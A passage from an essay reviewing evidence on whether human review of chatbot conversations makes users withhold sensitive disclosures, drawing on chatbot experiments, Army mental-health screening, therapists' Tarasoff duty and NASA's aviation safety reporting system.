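Two later studies are relevant to the delay, though neither tested it. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, asked 29 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The soldiers reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the military's official form or an anonymous version of it. They were told that nobody would watch the interview and that the recording would stay within the research team. Apparently they accepted a recording that researchers might study, as long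 as it did not reach their superiors. However, the virtual interview always came after the anonymous form, so the soldiers had already had time to think about the questions. In a larger second sample, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, used a chatbot to interview 188 people about using AI, sometimes secretly, in job interviews. All of them had consented to give researchers the transcript. Those who could not edit it still left about one identifying detail, such as a name, an employer or a date, in every four messages. A second group could edit freely before handing over the transcript, and their edited transcripts contained slightly more identifying details than before. For a third group, software underlined each detail and offered a vaguer substitute, and the number fell by 41 per cent.

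These people seem to have shared the details more by oversight than by choice. A red line under an employer's name reminded them that someone would read what they typed, after a consent form at the start had failed to keep this in their minds. The cookie notice in Stoycheff's experiment may have been a similar reminder. Because researchers received the transcripts of all three groups, the study cannot show what people would have typed if they had expected no reader.

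### When a human label draws people out

Some experiments have found the opposite of what Lucas found. In one, described by Dolan (2025) in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 participants chat with "Chatbot D12" and with "Sam", who was introduced as a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot with the same script, which asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. On average, participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, but their answers to D12 were more emotional.

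Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a human name and introduction on people who mostly doubted them, and 22 people are too few to show how large that effect is. Laban told Dolan that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude". The topics were also milder than the shameful or illegal matters on which computers have the clearest advantage in surveys.

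The two results can both be right, because Sam was a conversation partner, while the operator next door was also watching. People write more to a partner who they feel might understand them, and they may become more careful when they think someone is judging them. The supposed human in Lucas's experiment filled both roles, so the comfort of human company may have hidden part of the inhibiting effect of being watched. Human review adds an observer without that comfort, because the reply still comes from a machine and the user never meets the reviewer.

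In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 students who were learning to program each had two written tutoring sessions, one with a tutor labelled human and one with a tutor labelled AI. The same human wrote the replies in both. The students' ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, though, some said that a human tutor made them feel connected and work harder, while others said that with a human tutor they felt pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions.

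People may also disclose something because a human will read it. Lee (2020) describes a chatbot that encourages people to confide in it and passes what they write to a mental-health professional. Its users can benefit from having that reader. A ChatGPT user gains nothing directly from a contractor who rates the replies, but may gain a lot from a reviewer who notices that they are in danger.

### Promises to forget, and privacy policies

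If users fear what may happen to their words later, telling them that a chatbot will forget the conversation should put them at ease. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days. Half were introduced to it as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing. The others were introduced to it as a companion that would get to know them, and on the second day it displayed their previous conversation. Participants were asked about loneliness and lost relationships on one day and about films, sport and food on the other.

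Forgetting made participants more comfortable only when the painful questions came first, with comfort averaging about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. When participants talked about their hobbies first, the difference was no longer significant, and they enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion. One person who talked to the companion said, "I kept some responses vague."

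Answers to the emotional questions averaged 86 words with the stranger and 73 with the companion. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 3 fewer words with the stranger to 30 more, so they do not show that forgetting has no effect. Participants' ratings of their own honesty did not differ significantly either, and were close to the top of the scale in both groups, as one would expect of self-ratings. The stranger and the companion also differed in more than memory, so the experiment did not test forgetting alone.

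The stranger's promise was not strictly true, because the researchers stored every message to count words and trace faults, though they did not read the messages. ChatGPT's temporary chats also remain stored after they disappear from the user's screen.

A privacy policy can explain who handles users' data, but it may do little to change their behaviour. In *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gautam (2025) presented a short policy to half the users of a voice-based mental-health chatbot. Willingness to answer the chatbot's questions averaged 3.62 out of 5 with the policy and 3.48 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

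Gautam had calculated that the study needed 204 participants, but it had 26, all from personal networks. With so few, the result is compatible with a fall of 0.4 points or a rise of 0.7, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the Swiss experiment. Participants only rated how willing they would be to disclose things and never had to disclose anything. Those who had not heard the policy also scored nearly as well on a test of its contents as those who had. Willingness did vary with the sensitivity of the question, falling to 3.14 for the most sensitive ones.

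### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared chatbot users who were told that a person might later read their conversation with users who were told that nobody would. No randomised study seems to have made this comparison by late 2026, at least among the computer-science preprints where such work usually appears first. Even without such evidence, *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes giving teachers summaries of students' chats instead of transcripts, partly because exposing the transcripts might discourage students from asking for help.

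A trial that filled the gap would make clear to everyone that an AI writes the replies, and would vary only a notice beside the text box. Four notices of similar length would do:

- The replies may contain mistakes.
- Software checks this conversation for safety, and no person will read it.
- A trained reviewer who does not see your name may read this conversation later to improve the replies.
- A trained reviewer may read this conversation if software flags it, and may tell the police about a threat to others.

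The first notice shows how people behave when monitoring is not mentioned. The second tests whether people also react to surveillance by algorithms. All four notices have to be true, so the researchers could not read the second group's conversations themselves and would need software to score them.

To detect understated drinking, the researchers would need to know roughly how much each participant drinks. They could ask in a confidential survey that identifies people only by code number, then invite the heavier drinkers a month later to consult the chatbot about poor sleep. The chatbot would ask everyone about alcohol. A man who had reported seven bottles of wine a week in the survey might now admit to three. The survey answers may also be too low, but random assignment would spread that error evenly across the groups. The trial should also count people who leave when they see the notice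 and people who accept an offer to switch to a model that runs on their own computer. The second group would measure displacement.

Some participants will miss the notice. In a trial reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with about 500 people in each group, 79 per cent of those told that the chatbot intended to persuade them later recalled the statement. In the group that saw no label, 29.5 per cent remembered one saying that they were talking to an AI. Researchers should therefore ask what people recall, but keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who get it wrong. Otherwise they would repeat the weakness of Lucas's experiment.

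The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. About 100 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on fear in Lucas's experiment. The Swiss reminders had a smaller effect on disclosure. If 60 per cent of people would normally mention their drinking, detecting a reduction of that size would take about 940 people per group. If a fifth of them overlooked the notice and behaved as usual, it would take about 1,500.

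An experiment would need to cover more than one conversation, because people may get used to the monitoring notice. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients' accounts of themselves became more flattering over time with a virtual human, but franker with a text-based system.

OpenAI could run the trial on real users by showing a random selection of them the help-page warning in the chat window. Outside researchers would have to build their own chat service and pay people to use it. Paid participants are unlikely to ask for help breaking into someone's email while researchers are collecting data, so an outside trial could measure the chilling effect and displacement but could hardly measure deterrence.

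## What chatbot users hold back and what they still say

Some chatbot users share an account and know that anyone who logs in can read their conversations. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an account on ChatGPT or a similar service, and interviewed 36 such users at length. Most shared with relatives, friends or colleagues. About one in twelve shared with strangers, sometimes through websites that match people who want to split a subscription.

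The most common house rules concerned privacy, such as not reading each other's chats. Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted to reading them anyway. Some were curious, some wanted to learn how others phrased their requests, and one was keeping an eye on a younger sibling. After reading other people's chats, they suspected that others were reading theirs.

One interviewee thought of asking ChatGPT to tell their fortune from their birth date but held back. Another wrote more formally because other people could see every word. Interviewees also deleted conversations, used temporary chats or opened their own free accounts for private questions. A few wrote for their audience, including one who polished their English in practice conversations to make a better impression.

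Each of these habits would affect a provider differently. OpenAI can still examine a question that someone has moved from a shared ChatGPT account to a private one and, for a while, one that the user has deleted, but not the question about the fortune, which the user never typed. Chats written to impress may be the most misleading, because they don't look unusual.

Sharing an account probably inhibits people more than human review does. Someone who shares the account knows who wrote a message and can raise it with them, unlike a contractor on Project Lily. One interviewee asked ChatGPT after a quarrel whether their girlfriend was at fault, and she read the question and challenged them about it. Someone who shares the account is also more likely to look. Five in six interviewees had read someone else's chats, whereas the chance that a contractor opens any given ChatGPT conversation is unknown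 but presumably small.

Two interviewees did prefer to share an account with people they hardly knew. One of them felt more anonymous among strangers, but still worried about someone seeing the questions. Interviewees who shared casually with people they knew mostly avoided trivial personal chatter, while those who split the cost worried more about leaking personal data. Users monitored by a reviewer they don't know may therefore leave out identifying details before they leave out embarrassing subjects. The comparison with account sharing fails for anyone with something illegal to ask, who may fear being reported to the police more than any relative's opinion.

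All of this evidence relies on what people remembered and chose to tell. Song and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and they don't report how many interviewees held back. People who most dislike having their chats read have probably bought their own subscriptions, so the study would have missed them.

### Privacy controls and the willingness to confide

Most users have an account to themselves and rely on its settings to keep others out. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, tested how much such settings matter to 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional support at least once a month. The researchers examined 87 chatbot apps and listed nine controls. For each of four controls, participants imagined a chatbot that offered it and rated how having that control would change their willingness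 to talk to the chatbot about anxiety, depression or a troubled relationship, on a seven-point scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

Kwesi and colleagues used the option to delete a conversation as their baseline, so each coefficient compares a control with deletion, not with having no control. Local processing, in which the model runs on the user's own device, has a coefficient of −1.385, so the odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for deletion (*e*^−1.385 ≈ 0.25). The paper calls this a decrease in willingness, but it does not mean that local processing put most people off.

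The model's other parameters make it possible to estimate how often willingness rose or fell in absolute terms. The chance that a rating is neutral or lower is:

1 / (1 + e^−(threshold − coefficient))

The threshold between a neutral rating and the lowest rating above neutral is −1.25. For local processing, the difference is −1.25 + 1.385 = 0.135, which gives a 53 per cent chance of a neutral or lower rating and a 47 per cent chance of increased willingness. The same calculation with the threshold just below neutral (−3.10) gives a 15 per cent chance of decreased willingness.

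| Control | Odds of a higher rating, relative to deleting a conversation | Willingness rises | Willingness falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all its data | 1.07 | 79% | 4% |
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 78% | 4% |
| Chat without saving it to the history | 0.71 | 71% | 6% |
| Use the chatbot without logging in | 0.46 | 62% | 9% |
| Choose whether chats are private or public | 0.42 | 60% | 10% |
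| Switch off memory of earlier chats | 0.40 | 58% | 10% |
| Require a second login check | 0.40 | 58% | 10% |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 52% | 13% |
| Local processing | 0.25 | 47% | 15% |

The percentages are estimates for a typical white participant who uses a chatbot for anxiety and has average comfort confiding in one. They assume the comfort score is centred on its average, as the paper's description suggests. If it isn't, the shares of people whose willingness rose would probably be higher. Either way, even the least popular control attracted more people than it deterred.

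Of the nine controls, local processing would do the most to keep a provider from reading conversations. But 33 participants were confused about what it meant, and 22 assumed it would make the chatbot less capable. Deletion is easier to understand, and it protects against the readers many participants had in mind, such as a "snoopy spouse". It protects less well against human review, because someone may read a conversation before the user deletes it. The controls did not include a promise that nobody at the company would read the conversation, so the study cannot show how much such a promise would be worth.

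The offer to opt out of training alarmed some participants who had not thought about companies training models on their conversations. Participants also gave it the lowest ratings for how protected they would feel.

In their written comments, 116 participants (32.8 per cent) said that controls, particularly deletion, would let them speak more honestly. Slightly more, 121, doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 expressed both views. Fifty-nine (16.7 per cent) thought that no control could meaningfully protect them. But all the participants were responding to an imaginary chatbot, and being more willing to use it does not necessarily mean that they would tell it more.

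### Whether the purpose of the reading matters

Providers might hope that users would mind less if their conversations were read for a good cause. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which an outside organisation received their conversations. The scenarios randomly varied who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose and what the conversations were about. They also varied whether the user had consented or knew about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained personal identifiers. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate each use was and, separately, how much it would concern them.

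Consent and anonymisation had small effects on how appropriate the sharing seemed. It seemed 4.2 points less appropriate when nobody had told the user about the collection than when someone had asked for consent. Leaving in personal identifiers lowered appropriateness by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Telling users about the collection without asking their permission differed from asking by only 0.4 points.

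The purpose of sharing conversations made no detectable difference to how appropriate participants found it. Studying the risks of AI to society scored 0.4 points higher than improving users' experience, with a margin of error of about two points. Participants also rated hospitals, technology companies and university researchers similarly as recipients. Even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifiers, sharing all conversations with an American hospital to improve users' experience has an estimated appropriateness of about 41 out of 100 in the statistical model, below the midpoint. Removing all three safeguards would lower that estimate by less than eight points.

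Participants who read 30 similar paragraphs may have stopped noticing the details, which would shrink every effect. The scenarios also involved outside organisations rather than the provider's own reviewers, and their safety purpose was research on AI's risks to society, which is more remote than finding a user who is about to hurt themselves. Still, Tran and colleagues give providers little reason to expect that users will accept having their conversations read just because the purpose is safety.

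### Questions about abortion and miscarriage

The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so a question about pregnancy can seem legally dangerous in some states. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people assigned female at birth who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion.

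Fifteen of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about raising such subjects in general, and 11 had given a chatbot personal details such as their age, symptoms or the dates of their periods, but 12 of them felt differently about raising abortion. In states with a ban, six said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it, while two would ask or already had. In the other states, four would avoid it and five would not. With so few people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but most of the six who would avoid the subject in states with a ban gave the law as their reason. One said people there should assume that the data were "going straight to the authorities". A woman in Washington, where abortion is legal, feared that if she had once been curious about abortion, someone might later mistake a miscarriage for an abortion.

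Fifteen interviewees had also deliberately left things out of their conversations. A woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, because she did not want to share that. When Kaleva and colleagues screened her for the study, she rated her concern about chatbot privacy at only 2 out of 10, so she would have counted as unconcerned in a general survey.

Another interviewee left her age, location and cycle length out of her questions. She accepted that she was getting "general information in return for the general information" she put in. Anyone reviewing her conversations would see the topic of her questions but learn almost nothing about her. If she had a symptom that needed urgent attention, both the chatbot and the reviewer might miss it.

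### Why people go on confiding

People still tell chatbots a great deal. In Tran's sample, 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and agreement that their own conversations would stay private averaged 40 out of 100. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 per cent their finances and 27 per cent their mental health. Public collections of chatbot conversations contain health conditions and passport numbers, though people who donate their chats may be less guarded than others.

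Kwesi and colleagues report OpenAI's 2025 estimate that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about one in 800 of its weekly users at the time. Some people therefore still raise the subject despite monitoring, but the estimate doesn't measure how many stay silent because of it. If one in ten of the people who would otherwise have raised it had kept quiet, OpenAI would still have counted a million people a week, and about 110,000 more would be missing from the count.

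The gap between what people say about privacy and what they do may also be smaller than it looks. Tran's averages do not show that the participants who worried most were the ones who discussed their health, and advice on "health or wellness" could be about something that isn't sensitive, such as running shoes. People can disclose some things and withhold others, as at least eight of Kaleva's 18 interviewees did.

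Where the gap is real, users may not know about the monitoring, may have given up on privacy, or may need an answer more than they fear someone reading the chat. Simple ignorance does not fit well, since Tran's participants doubted that their chats would stay private, though they may not have known that contractors read ordinary conversations. Users in these studies mostly feared partners, advertisers, hackers and the police.

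Even users who understand the privacy risks may not think about them while they are busy with a task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used a replica of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as summarising emails. The material contained names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Eight students showed no sign of considering privacy and pasted in most of these details. In a second session, a panel with an option to mask such details appeared whenever a student tried to send them. This time eight of the ten masked at least some.

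The personal details were not the students' own, and the session with the panel always came second, so practice may have contributed to the change. But the change resembles what happened when Li and colleagues underlined identifying details in red. It was also narrow, since only one student looked for sensitive information that the panel had not flagged. A reminder like this might lead a user to remove a home address but still mention drinking a bottle of wine a night.

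Resignation explains less, because people who don't trust privacy settings can still limit what they tell a chatbot. The 59 people in the Duke study who thought that nothing could protect them still used chatbots for emotional support, but one of them would enter only what they were "comfortable with everyone on the face of the planet knowing". In Kaleva's study, at least 12 of the 18 both believed that companies probably kept deleted data and deliberately left things out of what they typed.

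Need best explains the most personal disclosures. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had conditions such as depression or post-traumatic stress and used chatbots for support. One woman turned to a chatbot because she faced a wait of four months or more for professional help. A man who had kept things from his therapist felt freer with ChatGPT because he knew it would not judge him, and another found it easier to discuss sexual anxiety with Copilot than with a doctor. Some of these people would have had no one to talk to if they had avoided conversations that the provider could monitor. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed a woman in Ohio who had asked a chatbot, during an abortion at home, how much bleeding should worry her. She could hardly get a useful answer without describing her symptoms.

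If people weigh their need against the risk, they should say less when the risk grows. The reluctance to ask about abortion in states that ban it fits this, although the numbers are small. But people can also stay silent for other reasons. Many of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees said they would want human help in a crisis because they thought a chatbot could not help them well enough. Some people who do not mention suicide to ChatGPT may have told a doctor instead, for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

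Some people disclose private details because they need an answer, but a student who pastes in a Social Security number that the task does not require may just be inattentive. Learning that humans review chats would probably affect these two kinds of disclosure differently. The reminder may lead people to leave out stray details, with little harm to anyone, but those with an urgent question and nobody else to ask will often still ask it. The divorced man might still ask whether it is dangerous to stop drinking suddenly, but leave out that he is seeking custody of a child. A reviewer would then learn about his drinking without knowing that a child might be at risk.

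## Health screening, therapy and pilot reports when confidentiality is limited or guaranteed

Armies, therapists and aviation authorities have long relied on people to volunteer damaging facts about themselves. An army doctor cannot treat nightmares that a soldier hides, and an aviation agency cannot correct a misleading procedure if pilots don't report the mistakes it causes. People in these settings may lose their careers or their freedom by disclosing such facts, whereas most participants in the chatbot experiments risked little more than embarrassment.

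### Soldiers coming home from Iraq

Every US soldier who returns from deployment must complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which includes questions about depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. A health professional reviews the answers with the soldier in person, and the answers go into the soldier's medical record. In 2011 the Army doctor Christopher Warner and eight colleagues published a test of how honestly soldiers answer. They studied an infantry brigade of 3,502 soldiers who completed the form in 2008. They invited 2,500 of these soldiers to answer some of the same questions in an anonymous survey, and 1,712 did.

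The results below come from *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* (Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues, 2013) and *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (Psychiatric News).

| Soldiers reporting | Routine form, with name | Anonymous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% |
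| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Concern about losing control or hurting someone | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Concern about conflicts with family | 5.4% | 8.6% |

Soldiers reported family conflicts about 1.6 times as often when they were anonymous as they did on the routine form, and suicidal thoughts nearly four times as often. The routine form therefore missed a larger share of the more serious problem, suicidal thoughts.

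Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3 per cent said they were uncomfortable answering the routine form honestly. Discomfort alone can hardly explain why about two-thirds of the cases in the anonymous survey seem to be missing from the routine form. Some soldiers may have hidden their symptoms without feeling uneasy. A former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that many soldiers believed a positive result would delay their return home, although this was never official policy.

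About 80 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts in the survey (4.7 per cent of 1,712 volunteers), compared with about 42 on the routine form (1.2 per cent of 3,502). The published test statistics fit a comparison between the volunteers and the whole brigade, rather than between two sets of answers from the same people, and the volunteers might have been unusually troubled. But even if all 42 were also volunteers, some 38 of the 80 must have left these thoughts off the routine form, unless they exaggerated in the survey. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* reported that the routine form was on a computer and the survey on paper. Since people tend to admit more on a computer, this difference probably narrowed the gap.

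The two questionnaires differed both in whether they carried a name and in whether anyone could act on the answers. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, came close to testing the effect of the name alone. They surveyed 611 British troops in Iraq. Every other person got a form that asked for name, service number and home address, and the rest answered anonymously. Both groups were promised that commanders would not see the answers and nobody would be referred for care. The anonymous forms showed 15 soldiers with probable PTSD (4.8 per cent), and the named forms showed five (1.7 per cent). Symptoms of common mental disorders were also more frequent on the anonymous forms (22.9 against 18.1 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. Some soldiers may not have believed the promise, since the survey team included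 military personnel.

In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), 789 members of the US National Guard answered two sets of questions about suicide, knowing that only one set could lead to a referral to military mental health staff. On the set that could not lead to a referral, 9.4 per cent reported current suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0 per cent on the other. The published percentages imply that about 46 people reported such thoughts only when no referral was possible, 29 reported them both times, and 18 reported them only when a referral was possible. Those 18 may have wanted help, or they may have understood the two sets of questions differently. The questions always came in the same order, which could also have affected the answers.

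Many soldiers will report mental health problems under their own names to outside researchers who promise not to identify them to the Army. Kessler and colleagues describe large Army surveys in which civilian researchers guaranteed that they would never share identifying information with the Army. Between 21 and 31 per cent of respondents still chose to remain anonymous, but those who identified themselves reported slightly more mental disorders than those who didn't. Because the soldiers chose whether to identify themselves, this comparison does not measure how giving a name affects what soldiers report.

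More privacy does not always produce more disclosure. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 324 male veterans to postal surveys with one of three levels of privacy. Rates of reported sexual abuse ranged from 13.6 to 33.3 per cent and were highest at the middle level. Each version drew only about 65 replies, and the researchers suspect that the privacy conditions affected who replied as well as what respondents admitted. All the men had applied for disability benefits for PTSD, so they had already told the government about some of their problems.

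ChatGPT users have less to fear from OpenAI than soldiers have from the Army, which controls their careers. Soldiers also have to answer a list of questions, so researchers can estimate how many hide suicidal thoughts by comparing their answers with an anonymous survey. ChatGPT users have no such list, so a user who avoids the subject leaves no answer to compare. But providers face the same trade-off as the Army. Warner's anonymous survey revealed many more soldiers in trouble, but nobody could identify them to offer help.

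### Therapists who must protect a potential victim

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist may do this by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, so the common description "duty to warn" is too narrow, as *Back to the Past in California* points out.

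Many other states adopted a similar duty, but some only permitted therapists to break confidentiality, and a few had no rule. The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate what the duty did to the number of killings. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version with nearly the same result, puts this at about 39 more homicides a year in an average state. In simplified form, the equation is:

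log of homicide rate = a × (mandatory duty) + b × (discretionary duty) + measured factors + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory duty" is 1 in years when a state had such a rule and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole country. The equation therefore compares changes over time between states. If homicides rose by 12 per cent in a state after it adopted the duty and by 7 per cent elsewhere over the same years, the estimated effect of the duty would be roughly 5 per cent. The measured factors include unemployment, police spending, beer taxes and cocaine use, and the data run from 1981 to 2003.

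Edwards proposes that patients hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment once therapists tell them about the duty. Therapists who fear a lawsuit may also turn dangerous patients away. Either way, the violent thoughts go untreated. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a 1993 survey, 60 per cent thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards concedes that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. He did not test whether patients' silence or therapists' caution did more harm.

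Several checks support Edwards's interpretation. The estimated effect was larger when he left out killings of strangers, whom a patient would be less likely to name in therapy. Homicides did not rise before the duty took effect. Laws that merely allowed therapists to warn had no clear effect, and the duties did not explain car theft, larceny or robbery.

It is still hard to infer the cause of a 5 per cent change from differences between states. Of the 32 states that Edwards lists as having a mandatory duty, or as likely to impose one, 18 are dated between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities. The year effect removes the national rise in violence, but crack reached different places at different times, and Edwards could measure its use only roughly, through drug-related deaths in the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests in the later ones. Edwards found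 no effect on robbery, which is reassuring because crack would probably have increased that too. But the estimate was nearly twice as high in an early draft, as Behar (2010) reported in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

The estimate is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British finding that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by this group would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5 per cent. The rise would be smaller if, as Edwards suggests, many of the additional killers were people whom the duty had kept out of treatment altogether. No data on individual patients show how many such people there were.

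A Maryland clinic provides more direct evidence that patients stay silent, though not that their silence leads to violence. Psychiatrist Fred Berlin of Johns Hopkins University describes it in *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (Psychiatric Times, 2014). Over ten years, 73 men unknown to the police came to the clinic because of possible child sexual abuse. In 1988 the state required psychiatrists to report what adult patients disclosed about such abuse in therapy, and in 1989 it extended the rule to the first assessment. The clinic had to tell patients about the rule in advance. The number of men coming forward this way and the number of disclosures during therapy both fell to nearly zero.

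Berlin argued that fewer abused children were identified as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. He was a critic of the rule, and his evidence comes from one clinic that had seen about seven such men a year. Some of the men may have found help elsewhere, and the figures do not show whether more children came to harm. But such a steep fall is unlikely to be due to chance. These patients knew that a disclosure would be reported, whereas participants in the Swiss experiment had only read a news article about surveillance.

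Therapy differs most from chatbots in the harm done when people stop confiding. A patient who avoids a therapist loses treatment that might have made him less dangerous, but it is far from clear that confiding in ChatGPT would have the same benefit. A therapist can also question a patient over several sessions before deciding whether a threat is serious, while someone reviewing a chat has only the text. Courts and legislatures impose the Tarasoff duty on therapists, whereas AI providers refer users to the police voluntarily.

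### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the details to pilots at other airlines.

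The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, started a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near-collisions. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

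NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA's involvement probably helped, but the FAA also promised reporters immunity and anonymity and agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. In return, aviation organisations urged their members to take part.

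Suppose a pilot accidentally strays into restricted airspace. She describes what happened on a NASA form and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name attached. Otherwise, the analyst may phone her for more details, and NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to her without keeping a copy. The analyst also deletes anything that could identify her or others, and may even replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

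NASA knows who the pilot is for a short time. She is protected because the analysts have no power over her and soon lose the link to her name. Many analysts are retired pilots or controllers, but NASA does not let them have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

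The pilot also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her, but it may learn about the same incident from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
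- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing. Some pilots file mainly for protection from the FAA, so the number of reports partly reflects how much pilots fear the agency.

In the early years, one report could protect everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it interfered with enforcement. Pilots' groups protested, and Bond accepted a compromise. A review that year found that the aviation community saw significant safety benefits in the system, while the FAA's own responses were largely negative. NASA says the reports contributed to several changes in procedure, but acknowledges that nobody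 can know how many accidents they prevented.

Pilots write to NASA so that a safety expert will read their reports, whereas ChatGPT users write to get an answer, and an overseer who reads their conversations uses them for another purpose. Offering users immunity would also be a poor way to learn about misuse. No provider would want to protect a fraudster for describing a fraud, and the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations.

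NASA's system is a better model for finding faults in the chatbot itself. An outside body could read conversations with account names removed and tell OpenAI about faults such as flattery, but have no power to close anyone's account. OpenAI could pay for this body without running it, as the FAA does with NASA's system. This would do little for a user in immediate danger, because nobody could help without knowing who the user was.

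### Names, punishment and advance notice

The table compares what readers in these settings know and can do with OpenAI's two kinds of human review.

| Setting | Does the reader know who is speaking? | What can the reader do? | Do people know the rule in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine Army form | Yes | Refer the soldier for treatment | Yes, but many feared a delay that was not policy |
| Warner's anonymous survey | No | Nothing to the individual | Yes |
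| British form with a name | Yes | Nothing, by promise | Yes |
| Therapy under a mandatory duty | Yes | Warn the victim or call the police | If the therapist explains it |
| NASA's reporting system | Briefly | Pass on crimes and accidents only | Yes |
| OpenAI contractors rating replies | Not by name | Rate and criticise the reply | Only if they look it up |
| OpenAI staff reading flagged chats | They can act on the account | Close the account or tell the police | Only if they look it up |

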